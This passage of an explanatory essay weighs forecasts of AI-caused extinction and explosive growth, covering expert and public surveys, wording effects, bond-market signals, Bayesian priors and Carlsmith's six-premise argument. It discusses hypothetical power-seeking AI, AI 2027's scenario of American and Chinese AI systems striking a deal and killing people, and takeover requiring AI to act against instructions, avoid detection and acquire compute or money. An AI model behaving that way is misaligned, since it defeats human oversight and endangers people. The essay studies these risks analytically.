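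The median had been 5 percent in 2023, so it doubled in a little over a year. That probably overstates the change in opinion, because people tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift can move the median from one round number to the next. The mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. The question is also broader than Hubinger's claim, since it covers outcomes in which people survive but have no power, even five centuries from now.

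Amodei's combination of hope and fear is common in the field. In the 2023 round of its survey, AI Impacts asked the same researchers to imagine machines outperforming people at every task and to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. About 68 percent considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists gave at least 5 percent to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Most of the pessimists gave at least 5 percent to an extremely good one.

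Extinction is rarely researchers' main concern about AI. Portfolio reports that 83 percent of respondents in the latest round thought AI spreading false information warranted substantial or extreme concern, while 46 percent thought the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 researchers, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern in a free-text answer. A person can give extinction a 10 percent chance and still spend more time worrying about deepfakes, so these results don't show that researchers consider extinction very unlikely.

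In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers what speed of progress would make them most optimistic, and 34 percent chose faster, 34 percent slower and 29 percent the current speed. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced models. The two surveys used different questions and samples, so the difference in their results is only a rough guide to how far opinion moved after the Hugging Face attack.

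The low response rate is the most common reason to distrust the AI Impacts results. A commenter on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that researchers who aren't concerned about AI might not open a survey about it. AI Impacts checked the 2023 round and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This makes it less likely that traits such as seniority skewed the results, but AI Impacts could not check whether people who never answered held different opinions.

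The sample also contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less of their research. Some people from these companies are more worried than the median respondent. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 percent or more. But Palisade Research, the non-profit that conducted the interviews, found its subjects through its own contacts and says they are not representative.

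Groups that people join because they worry about extinction predictably give high estimates. In February 2026, the median estimate among 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk was a 25 percent chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

### Superforecasters and experts

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to test whether argument could bring such estimates closer together. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chances of various disasters alone, then debated their forecasts in teams. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records on short-range questions, such as those about elections and wars. Because FRI could not reward people after human extinction for having predicted it, it paid participants partly for predicting what the others would say.

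FRI published the results in 2023. The table gives the median answers, with extinction defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | 2.1% | 12% |

News reports often quote only one group's estimate. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, for instance, gives the tournament's figure for extinction as near 3 percent. That was the experts' estimate, about eight times the superforecasters'.

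Four months of discussion hardly changed either group's view. FRI tried again in 2023 with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, who read and debated each other's arguments for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) suggest a reason for this. They used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on Lex Fridman's technology podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. The optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about what AI will be able to do and what would follow from it, and seldom about present facts. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable and describe current AI in similar terms.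 But LeCun expects people to correct failures as they occur, whereas Yampolskiy thinks there will be no second chance. Neither can look up the answer, so two reasonable people could debate for months without either changing their mind.

In 2025, FRI scored those of the tournament's short-range questions that had been resolved. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10 percent, and experts had given them about 25 percent.

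This is a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' judgment of how fast AI is progressing. It less clearly discredits their estimate of extinction risk, because someone can be wrong about the speed of progress and still be right that people will keep control of the resulting AI. FRI found little sign that the participants who did best on the short-range questions were systematically either more or less worried about extinction than the others.

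### Will AI be electricity, the printing press or something bigger?

Since mid-2025 FRI has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of several hundred experts, plus forecasters and members of the public. FRI asked them to rank AI's eventual importance against earlier technologies. They most often chose "technology of the century", comparable to electricity or the car, according to Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment*. The panel gave AI roughly a one in three chance of mattering as much as the printing press. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median expert expected AI to be a technology of the century by 2040.

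These answers are closer to the normal technology view than to either extreme, although a change on the scale of electrification would still be large. The experts expect faster progress than the public does, but slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies.

Ezra Karger, an economist who works with FRI, and his colleagues asked economists between October 2025 and February 2026 how likely three scenarios for AI in 2030 were. In the slow scenario, AI is an assistant. In the moderate one, it is a collaborator and can drive a car as well as a person. In the rapid one, it does years of research in days and can work in any home or factory as cheaply and dependably as a person. The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance.

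Their median forecasts for productivity growth in 2050 were about 2, 3 and 4 percent a year in the three scenarios. So even if AI could do nearly everything by 2030, the typical economist would expect growth only to double, though some put it above 10 percent a year.

Karger and colleagues then split the variation in forecasts of growth in 2030 by type of disagreement. Disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to the economy explained about 16 percent of the variation, roughly 50 times as much as disagreement about what AI will be able to do. Convincing these economists that AI will soon be much more capable would therefore hardly change their forecasts for 2030. They would also have to believe that businesses could turn the new capabilities into output, which is the same issue Jones and Tonetti raised with their argument about weak links.

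### Forecasts by AI systems

AI systems now make forecasts about AI too. In the Financial Times in September 2026, the economist Tim Harford described the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), a project involving Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified the first superforecasters. Its AI forecasters estimate the chances that AI will cause harms ranging from a thousand deaths to the deaths of a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of the largest harm at less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5 percent.

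The smaller harms are the most useful part of the design. If AI forecasters give an accident killing a thousand people a 10 percent chance each year, people can compare that forecast with how often such accidents happen. A good record on these accidents would make the forecasts of larger disasters somewhat more credible, though a system that predicts industrial accidents well could still be bad at predicting a takeover.

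In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question in November. Their median answer was 10 percent, and nine out of ten models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. When researchers answered the same question in 2023, nine out of ten gave answers between 0 and 70 percent. Kauk thinks the models are largely repeating an average of what people have written, so their agreement may not reflect good judgment. Surveys, experts or forecasters were mentioned in 18 percent of the models' explanations. More expensive models gave higher figures, from 7 percent for the cheapest to 13 percent for the most expensive, and Kauk could not establish why.

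If the models learned their 10 percent estimate partly from researchers, it is not further support for the researchers' 10 percent.

### The public

Ordinary Americans sound more worried than most experts. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53 percent said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Sixty-three percent thought it at least somewhat likely that people would lose control of AI. Yet 85 percent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

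The American public is less optimistic than AI experts about AI's effects, but it also expects slower progress. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, which Portfolio cites, 17 percent of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56 percent of AI experts. On FRI's panel, members of the public forecast slower progress than the experts in 71 percent of cases. They expected AI to assist with 10 percent of American working hours in 2030, while the experts expected 18 percent.

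This is a strange combination if people fear AI because they expect it to become very powerful soon. YouGov's question had no deadline, so many people may have had a distant danger in mind, or they may have answered "somewhat likely" to express dislike of where things are heading. "Somewhat likely" could also mean 20 percent to one person and 60 percent to another, so we can't infer the public's p(doom) from the poll.

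### How wording changes the answers

Answers to the AI Impacts question depend on its wording. In 2023, researchers who were asked the general question about extinction or disempowerment gave a median of 5 percent. Another group was asked about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and gave a median of 10 percent. The second figure should not be higher, because a catastrophe from one cause can't be more likely than a catastrophe from any cause. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

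AI Impacts also asked about the same future in terms of tasks and in terms of jobs. In the latest round, researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and the same chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation by 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so it is hard to see why the second should take 56 years longer. The gap matters as much for forecasts of labour displacement as for those of extinction, because a newspaper could use the same survey to report that human work will last another 16 years or another 72 years.

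The share of people who seem worried also changes with the question. In 2023, between 41 and 51 percent of researchers, depending on the wording, gave more than a 10 percent chance to extinction or severe disempowerment, according to IFLScience. When they were asked instead to divide 100 percent among good and bad outcomes, 38 percent gave at least 10 percent to the extremely bad ones. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported objections from critics who thought the 2023 survey's framing encouraged alarming answers. The 38 percent figure suggests that they were partly right, but also that the concern doesn't disappear under a more neutral question.

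*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard, surveyed before an event on existential risk, gave a mean estimate of 50.5 percent for the chance of an existential disaster from AI. The organisers had adapted an AI Impacts question to which researchers gave a mean of 16.2 percent. They added the word "unimpeded", which may have led people to imagine that nobody would try to prevent the disaster, and asked them to choose a range instead of writing a number. The audience was also self-selected, since its members had chosen to attend an event on the subject.

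The format of the answer has the largest effect. In a follow-up to its tournament, FRI asked members of the public about the risk of extinction in two ways. Some gave a percentage. Others saw examples of very unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". The median was about 5 percent in the first group and about 1 in 15 million in the second, which is about 750,000 times lower.

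People who answer in percentages tend to use whole numbers, so anyone who thinks the risk is tiny but real may write 1 percent. The "1 in X" format makes tiny risks easy to express, but its examples may also push people towards tiny answers by putting extinction in the same class as lightning. The 1 in 15 million figure is therefore not reliable evidence of the public's real opinion. The experiment mostly shows that many people don't have a definite number in mind before they are asked. Superforecasters have much more practice with small probabilities, but most AI researchers don't, and the AI Impacts survey asks them for percentages.

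Some questions measure something other than what the headlines report. FRI asked its panel what percentage of panellists would eventually choose each of its three scenarios for 2030 as the best match for reality. The average answer for rapid progress was 23 percent, which FRI then described as a 23 percent chance. But an expert who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23 percent of colleagues to call it rapid.

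The word "catastrophe" causes similar trouble. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts considered 24 risks over three rounds, seeing one another's reasoning between rounds. They judged that, if nobody changed course, 18 of the risks each had a more than 10 percent chance of catastrophic results by 2030. A catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Because $100 billion is less than a thousandth of what the world economy produces in a year, a very expensive cyberattack could qualify. This definition helps explain why the finding sounds far worse than the AI Impacts result.

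Hinton called a p(doom) of 10 percent "not unreasonable" in a BBC interview, but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Harford doubts that exchanging such numbers is a good way to start a serious conversation. It is a separate question whether such probabilities can mean anything.

### What interest rates imply

Investors also make forecasts, and they have money at stake. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high if investors expected either extreme soon. EMH stands for the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors know.

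Saving is less attractive if everyone may be dead by the time a bond pays out. It is also less attractive if everyone will be rich, because an extra $1,000 means little to someone who already has everything they want. In both cases people would rather spend now or borrow, so interest rates would have to rise to attract savings. This makes interest rates unusually informative, because they would rise in either case, while shares might rise on news of abundance and fall on news of doom. But we couldn't tell from a high rate which of the two investors expected.

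In the simplest version of the theory, the real interest rate is roughly the sum of people's impatience, the yearly chance of extinction, and the growth rate multiplied by a number that measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. The table is based on an impatience of 1 percent a year and the assumption that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. The fast case uses the 18 percent growth in Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario.

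| What investors expect over the next ten years | Real interest rate on a ten-year loan |
|---|---|
| 2 percent growth | 3.0% |
| 10 percent chance of extinction, otherwise 2 percent growth | 4.1% |
| 10 percent chance of 18 percent growth, otherwise 2 percent growth | 3.8% |
| 10 percent chance of each extreme, otherwise 2 percent growth | 5.0% |
| 18 percent growth for certain | 19.2% |

An investor who was sure of explosive growth would demand an interest rate far above any in the bond market. But a 10 percent chance of extinction adds only about one percentage point to real interest rates, and a 10 percent chance of explosive growth adds slightly less. Ordinary factors such as government borrowing can move real rates by that much.

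Chow, Halperin and Mazlish compared growth forecasts with the yields of inflation-linked bonds in several countries, and found that real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. Long-term real rates were low at the time, so they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within the next few decades. This is strong evidence that investors as a group were not confident of either extreme, but much weaker evidence that they put the chance below 10 percent.

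Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried another test in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), looking at US bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. If each new model made investors expect an extreme outcome sooner, yields should have risen. On average, long-term yields instead fell and stayed lower for weeks. According to the paper's economic model, investors had lowered their expectations of growth, their estimate of the chance of an extreme outcome, or both. The result is surprising, but it rests on only a few major releases, and other news affects bond prices in any given week.

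Interest rates may be a poor measure of what investors expect from AI. If AI enriches the owners of capital while most workers lose income, worried workers may save more, which pushes rates down even as the economy grows quickly. Rates can also rise without anyone expecting explosive growth, because companies that borrow to build data centres compete with other borrowers for savings. Money and Banking estimates that AI-related investment was adding about one percentage point to American growth by early 2026.

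Investors who correctly expect either extreme may also be unable to profit enough to move the market. Someone who expects extinction in 2035 can gain only by borrowing now and spending the money before then. Few banks will give a person a large 30-year loan to spend on holidays, and a borrower who turns out to be wrong will be poor in old age. Those who expect explosive growth can bet against long-term bonds, but they may have to pay for years to hold that bet before other investors agree with them.

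The economist Tyler Cowen asks doomers whether they are short the market, meaning whether they have bet that share prices will fall. He suspects that people who talk about the end of the world but keep ordinary savings don't fully believe what they say. But a short position would be a poor test of belief in *AI 2027*, because in its race ending the economy booms until the machines kill nearly everyone. A short seller would lose money for years and probably be killed before the bet could pay off. Ordinary savings also make sense for someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent, because by that estimate there is still a 90 percent chance that they will need a pension.

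Doomers can bet on extinction and still have time to use the money if the other side pays upfront. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity had not gone extinct by 1 January 2030. This amounts to a loan at a real interest rate of about 5.5 percent a year. If neither man cares when he gets the money, Yudkowsky comes out ahead on average only if the chance of extinction is above 50 percent. Caplan's argument for the bet, which also applies to Cowen's challenge, is that people who are confident of doom should be willing to borrow at rates that others would refuse. But a doomer who thinks the chance is one in ten would be right to turn down this loan.

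## Is a scenario less probable because it is extreme?

Many people who hear that AI might end humanity, or abolish most paid work, think the idea is too extreme to be likely. Their reason is usually that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, that detailed stories about the future rarely come true, or that many past predictions of disaster were wrong. All three arguments concern how probable a scenario is, which is a separate matter from how much weight a government should give it.

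### Extraordinary claims

In September 2026 Amodei warned that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* responded by citing the Manhattan Project as a model. In 1942 physicists working on the atomic bomb worried that an explosion might start a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reaction could release energy faster than the air would lose it, and found it could not.

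The physicists neither dismissed the idea because it was extreme nor believed it because the stakes were high. As Homeland Security News Wire notes, we can infer little about an outcome's probability from its severity. So severity is no reason to lower the probability either. Size is sometimes a guide to probability. Huge earthquakes are rarer than small ones, for example, but we know that from counting earthquakes. Rabies almost always kills once symptoms appear, so death, the extreme outcome, is the one to expect.

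A claim is extraordinary in the relevant sense if we had good reason to doubt it before seeing the evidence. Bayes' rule then gives the effect of the evidence:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose someone starts with a probability, or prior, of 1 in 1,000, which is odds of 1 to 999. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 changes the odds to 100 to 999, or a probability of about 9 percent. The claim is still probably false despite the strong evidence, so the slogan is right about claims with a low prior. The table applies the same evidence to other priors.

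| Prior | Odds before | Odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 to 9 | 100 to 9 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 to 99 | 100 to 99 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 999 | 100 to 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 to 999,999 | 100 to 999,999 | 0.01% |

Two people could agree about the evidence and still end up at 92 percent and 0.01 percent because their priors differ. The evidence about AI is also probably much weaker than 100 to 1. Suppose the attack on Hugging Face was twice as likely in a world where AI systems tend to acquire dangerous, lasting goals as in a world where they merely persist at tasks. Learning of the attack would raise a prior of 1 in 1,000 to only about 2 in 1,000. So most of the disagreement must be about the prior.

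### Which past cases count?

People often base a prior on a reference class, a group of past cases that seem similar. Sceptics compare AI to past inventions, none of which has killed humanity. Doomers compare it to a more intelligent species, and point out that such species have displaced less intelligent ones and that chimpanzees now survive only where humans let them.

Under a rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, something that has not happened in *n* trials has a 1 in (*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next one. If there have been 1,000 major inventions, the chance that the next one kills everyone is about 1 in 1,000. But someone could object that most inventions, such as the zip, could never have killed everyone, and count only those that might have, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. If there are three of those, the rule gives 1 in 5, so the estimate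 depends heavily on which inventions we count.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls the comparison with species suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. A single human without education or tools might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, so human power may owe as much to culture and technology as to intelligence. Most importantly, chimpanzees did not steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of how they build AI.

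The best reason to choose one reference class over another is that its members share whatever causes the outcome. Inventions have been fairly safe partly because they do nothing until someone uses them, but this becomes less true of AI systems as they plan and act for themselves. Species displace each other because they compete for the same land and food. AI belongs in the same class as species only if it would compete with people for resources, and the usual reason to expect that is instrumental convergence.

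Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this part of the case is unproven. Concern about AI systems disempowering humanity rests on a strong version of instrumental convergence, and he thinks the leading arguments for it, including mathematical theorems about power-seeking, fail. It is much easier to show that some extra power would be useful for most goals than to show that AI systems would seek enough of it to disempower everyone. If Thorstad is right, doomers can't use the history of species to justify a high prior. But an unproven claim may still be true, so his argument doesn't justify a tiny prior either.

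A person can combine several reference classes. Suppose someone gives 90 percent weight to the history of inventions, with its 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction, and 10 percent to the history of species, with a 50 percent chance. The combined prior is 5.1 percent. With only 1 percent weight on species, it is still 0.6 percent. The 50 percent is a guess, but almost any large figure would have a similar effect. A prior well below 1 in 1,000 requires extreme confidence that AI is unlike a rival species, and it is hard to see what would justify that confidence.

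Extreme abundance raises the same problem. Growth of 18 percent a year looks absurd next to the steady 1.9 percent in the United States since 1870, but less so if the reference class is the farming and industrial revolutions, each of which made the world economy grow many times faster than before. However, that class contains only two cases, and neither change took place within a decade or two.

### Detailed stories

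Adding a detail to a story can only lower the probability that the whole story is true, so a scenario can be improbable even if each of its steps is likely. If a scenario needs six steps, and each has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all six is 0.8^6, or about 26 percent.

The race ending of *AI 2027* depends on many steps, including a close race with China, a deal between American and Chinese AI systems, and an attack with biological weapons in 2030. The Citrini memo gives the unemployment rate to one decimal place and the size of the fall in share prices. It is very unlikely that every part of either story will come true. Yudkowsky himself warned against such stories in his essay *Burdensome Details*, where he mocks a futurist who predicts an arms race and claims to know that it will involve China.

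Readers tend to make the opposite mistake and find a detailed story more believable. In an experiment reported in 1983, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer description can't be more probable, but 85 percent of the students chose it.

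Some students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by changing the wording to a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57 percent still rated "feminist bank teller" as more likely. When students bet on one of the descriptions for a chance to win $10, 56 percent chose the feminist bank teller. Training helped somewhat, but 36 percent of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made the mistake.

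Professional forecasters also rated a detailed scenario as more probable than a broader one that included it. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14 percent on average. Another group put the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended at 0.47 percent. In a similar test, students put the chance of a California earthquake causing a deadly flood at 3.1 percent, and the chance of a deadly flood anywhere in North America at 2.2 percent.

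The forecasters have a partial defence. Each group saw only one question, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. The invasion may have reminded the second group of a way for relations to break down that the first group had not considered. If so, the first group's estimate was too low, and the story helped the second group avoid that mistake. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and help show an outcome is feasible, but they think using scenarios to judge probability can be highly misleading.

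Reading *AI 2027* could therefore improve someone's estimate of the risk or inflate it. Counting cases is one way to avoid inflating it. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had suffered a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had suffered one, 65 percent gave a higher figure for the narrower group. When they asked for numbers out of 100 men, only 25 percent made this mistake. A reader of *AI 2027* could similarly imagine 100 futures, ask in how many AI kills everyone, and then how many of those include a deal with a Chinese system.

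### Many routes to the same outcome

The exact events in *AI 2027* may have almost no chance of happening, but people could still lose control of AI in some other way. The Citrini memo could be wrong about share prices and mortgages, and unemployment could still rise past 10 percent, as it does in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario.

Suppose there are five independent routes to a catastrophe, each with a 5 percent chance. The chance of avoiding all of them is 0.95^5, or about 77 percent, so the chance of catastrophe is about 23 percent. Someone could correctly call each route improbable and still badly underestimate the total. Tversky and Kahneman note that thinking in scenarios encourages this error. People find it easy to picture a careful plan succeeding through a sequence of likely steps, and harder to add up the many unlikely ways it could fail.

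But the routes to an AI catastrophe are probably not independent. Takeover by hacking, engineered disease or persuasion would each need a very capable system with the wrong goals. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that such a system exists, and that each of the five routes then has a 50 percent chance of success. Each route still has an overall chance of 5 percent, but the chance of catastrophe is only 9.7 percent, because no route can succeed in the other 90 percent of cases.

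Listing many routes to an outcome also makes it easy to exaggerate the outcome's probability. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that slightly overestimating each of many routes greatly overestimates the total. If 20 mutually exclusive routes each have a 0.5 percent chance and someone gives each 2 percent, their total is 40 percent instead of 10. According to the post, people rarely do this sum explicitly, and instead say that there are many ways for things to go wrong and leave the listener to imagine a large number.

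### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith tried to avoid both errors by breaking the danger into six broad premises, without specifying a country, weapon or company. He estimated the probability that each premise would hold by 2070, assuming the earlier ones did, and multiplied the probabilities.

| Premise | Credence | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what power is useful for | 65% | 65% |
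| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build flawed ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some flawed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power destroys most of humanity's potential | 95% | 5.1% |

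Carlsmith's total was about 5 percent in April 2021, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 percent. He asked readers to treat the numbers as very tentative. His total ranged from about 1 percent with optimistic inputs to about 40 percent with pessimistic ones. Certainty about the first premise would raise the original total only to 8 percent, so a reader can be sure that very capable AI is coming and still think that people will probably keep control of it.

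Yudkowsky and others object that multiplying the probabilities of a long list of stages biases the answer downward, an error they call the multiple stage fallacy. Most people are reluctant to assign any premise a probability as high as 98 percent, so the result falls whenever someone adds another premise. When people estimate the later premises, they also forget to account for how much they would have learned if the earlier ones had come true.

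For example, suppose someone thinks the world is equally likely to be dangerous, in which case each of six steps has a 95 percent chance, or fairly safe, in which case each has a 65 percent chance. The chance that all six happen is the average of 0.95^6 and 0.65^6, which is 41 percent. Using the average chance of 80 percent for every step gives only 26 percent, because it ignores the evidence from earlier steps. If the first five happen, the person should conclude that the world is probably dangerous and give the sixth a 91 percent chance.

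Carlsmith discusses these biases himself, and adds that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false, so his total is a lower limit. He checked it with a version that has only three premises and again got about 5 percent, though he admits he was used to thinking in terms of six. He also makes the good point that a short argument can leave out steps as easily as a long one can add unnecessary ones. The multiplication is correct if the credences are, and someone who skips it and just states 50 percent hasn't shown that their number is better.

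A more serious difficulty is that we can describe either outcome as the one that needs many steps. For humanity to keep control, companies may have to notice the problem, agree that it is serious, solve it, use the solution even when it costs them money, and stop rivals from ignoring it, all before the systems become too powerful. If each step has an 80 percent chance of success and any failure is fatal, six such steps give a 26 percent chance of survival. Carlsmith's estimate instead includes a chance that people recover from failures, and he expects early accidents to lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps bans. The estimate therefore depends largely on whether people can recover from a failure.

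Carlsmith also had a general doubt about his conclusion because his picture felt like "a very specific way things could go". He suspected that such visions of the future are usually wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them considered. He tried to account for this in his total, but couldn't say exactly how.

### Specific stories and general warnings

Anyone who warns about AI with a specific story is therefore describing something improbable, and critics can attack each part of it. A general warning is more likely to be true, but it is hard to test and critics can dismiss it as vague. Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end* reports that Coxon wrote on X after he resigned that he needed to get better at explaining how AI would end humanity, but that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". In the same article, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade,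 a security researcher who advises OpenAI on frontier risks, called the arguments "sci-fi".

Showing that one story wouldn't work lowers the total probability less than critics may hope. Gulf News reports that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, concluded in a 2025 study that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of strict safeguards in the systems that control them. But if nuclear war were one of the five independent routes with a 5 percent chance each, ruling it out completely would lower the total only from 23 to 19 percent.

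Doomers sometimes reply that they don't need to explain how AI would defeat humanity, since a person can expect to lose to the chess program Stockfish without predicting its moves. But that expectation is based on the many games that chess programs have won against people. There is no such record for superintelligence, so doomers need another basis for their confidence.

It is better to test claims that many scenarios share. Almost any takeover, whatever the weapon, would require AI systems to act against instructions, avoid detection and obtain computing power or money. Researchers can measure each of these abilities, and companies can record how often their systems do such things unprompted. If systems did them less often as they became more capable, all of these takeover scenarios would become less likely. Economists can test job-loss scenarios in the same way. If employment kept growing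 in the occupations where people use AI most, that would be evidence against both the Citrini memo and milder forecasts of displacement.

### Failed predictions

algon33, in *the doomers were right*, summarises the historical case against alarm: people once feared that television would destroy the ability to read, that coffee shops would ruin the social order and that machines would put textile workers out of work, while Socrates worried about what books would do to memory. LeCun has compared fears about AI to fears about coffee. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) adds that expectations of a technological apocalypse have been so common, and have spread in such similar ways, that they suggest a common pattern.

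This argument is strongest on how much evidence an alarm provides. If people would raise an alarm about 90 percent of harmless technologies and 99 percent of deadly ones, the likelihood ratio is only 1.1, so hearing the alarm should hardly change anyone's mind. But it shouldn't make anyone feel safer. A smoke detector that goes off whenever someone makes toast doesn't make the house less likely to burn down. Palladium accepts this when it says that the reasoning behind each prediction needs a separate assessment.

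Some of the failed predictions were partly right. Power looms put hand-loom weavers out of work, though other jobs replaced theirs. In 1964 a committee of American academics and activists warned President Johnson that automation would break the link between work and income. More than twice as many Americans have jobs today, so the warning has been wrong about total employment for at least 60 years. But that record is weaker evidence about AI that could also do the new jobs.

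Other predictions may have failed because people acted on them. Carlsmith says that in 1950 he would have expected more countries to build and use nuclear weapons than have done so, and he thinks people have sometimes limited dangerous technologies more than their incentives would suggest. A warning that leads to treaties and safeguards can look foolish afterwards. But this explanation only applies where people acted, so it can't explain why coffee shops didn't harm society as predicted.

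### What survivors can learn from surviving

No invention has killed humanity, but if one had, nobody would be here to discuss it. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a simple model to show why this leads survivors to underestimate the risk of catastrophe.

Suppose half of 1,000 inhabited planets suffer a huge disaster, and only one in ten of the affected populations survives. Fifty populations then have a disaster in their past and 500 do not. Only 9 percent of the 550 remaining populations would find a disaster in their history, although the true rate was 50 percent. The deadlier the disaster, the more these histories understate its rate, and if nobody ever survived it, no remaining population would find one in its past.

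Tegmark and Bostrom's *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* examines some people's fear that a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York might create a black hole or a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. The Earth's survival through billions of years of natural collisions doesn't show that the risk is low, because observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the ages of planets. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before disaster could strike, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that natural disasters of this kind happen at most about once in a billion years. Their method covers only dangers unrelated to human activity, so it can't be used to estimate the risk from AI.

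Survivors can still learn something from disasters that fell short of extinction. If inventions often came close to killing everyone, we would expect our history to include some that killed a third of humanity, but it includes none. Survivorship bias also doesn't affect the evidence on labour displacement, because people survive mass unemployment and can record it.

Philosophers disagree about whether survival itself counts as evidence. In an example from John Leslie, a prisoner faces a firing squad of 50 marksmen, and they all miss. He would not have lived to notice any other result, but he still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, humanity's survival may be some evidence that past inventions were not very dangerous. That would be a reason to trust AI only to the extent that it resembles those inventions.

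### Forecasts about AI

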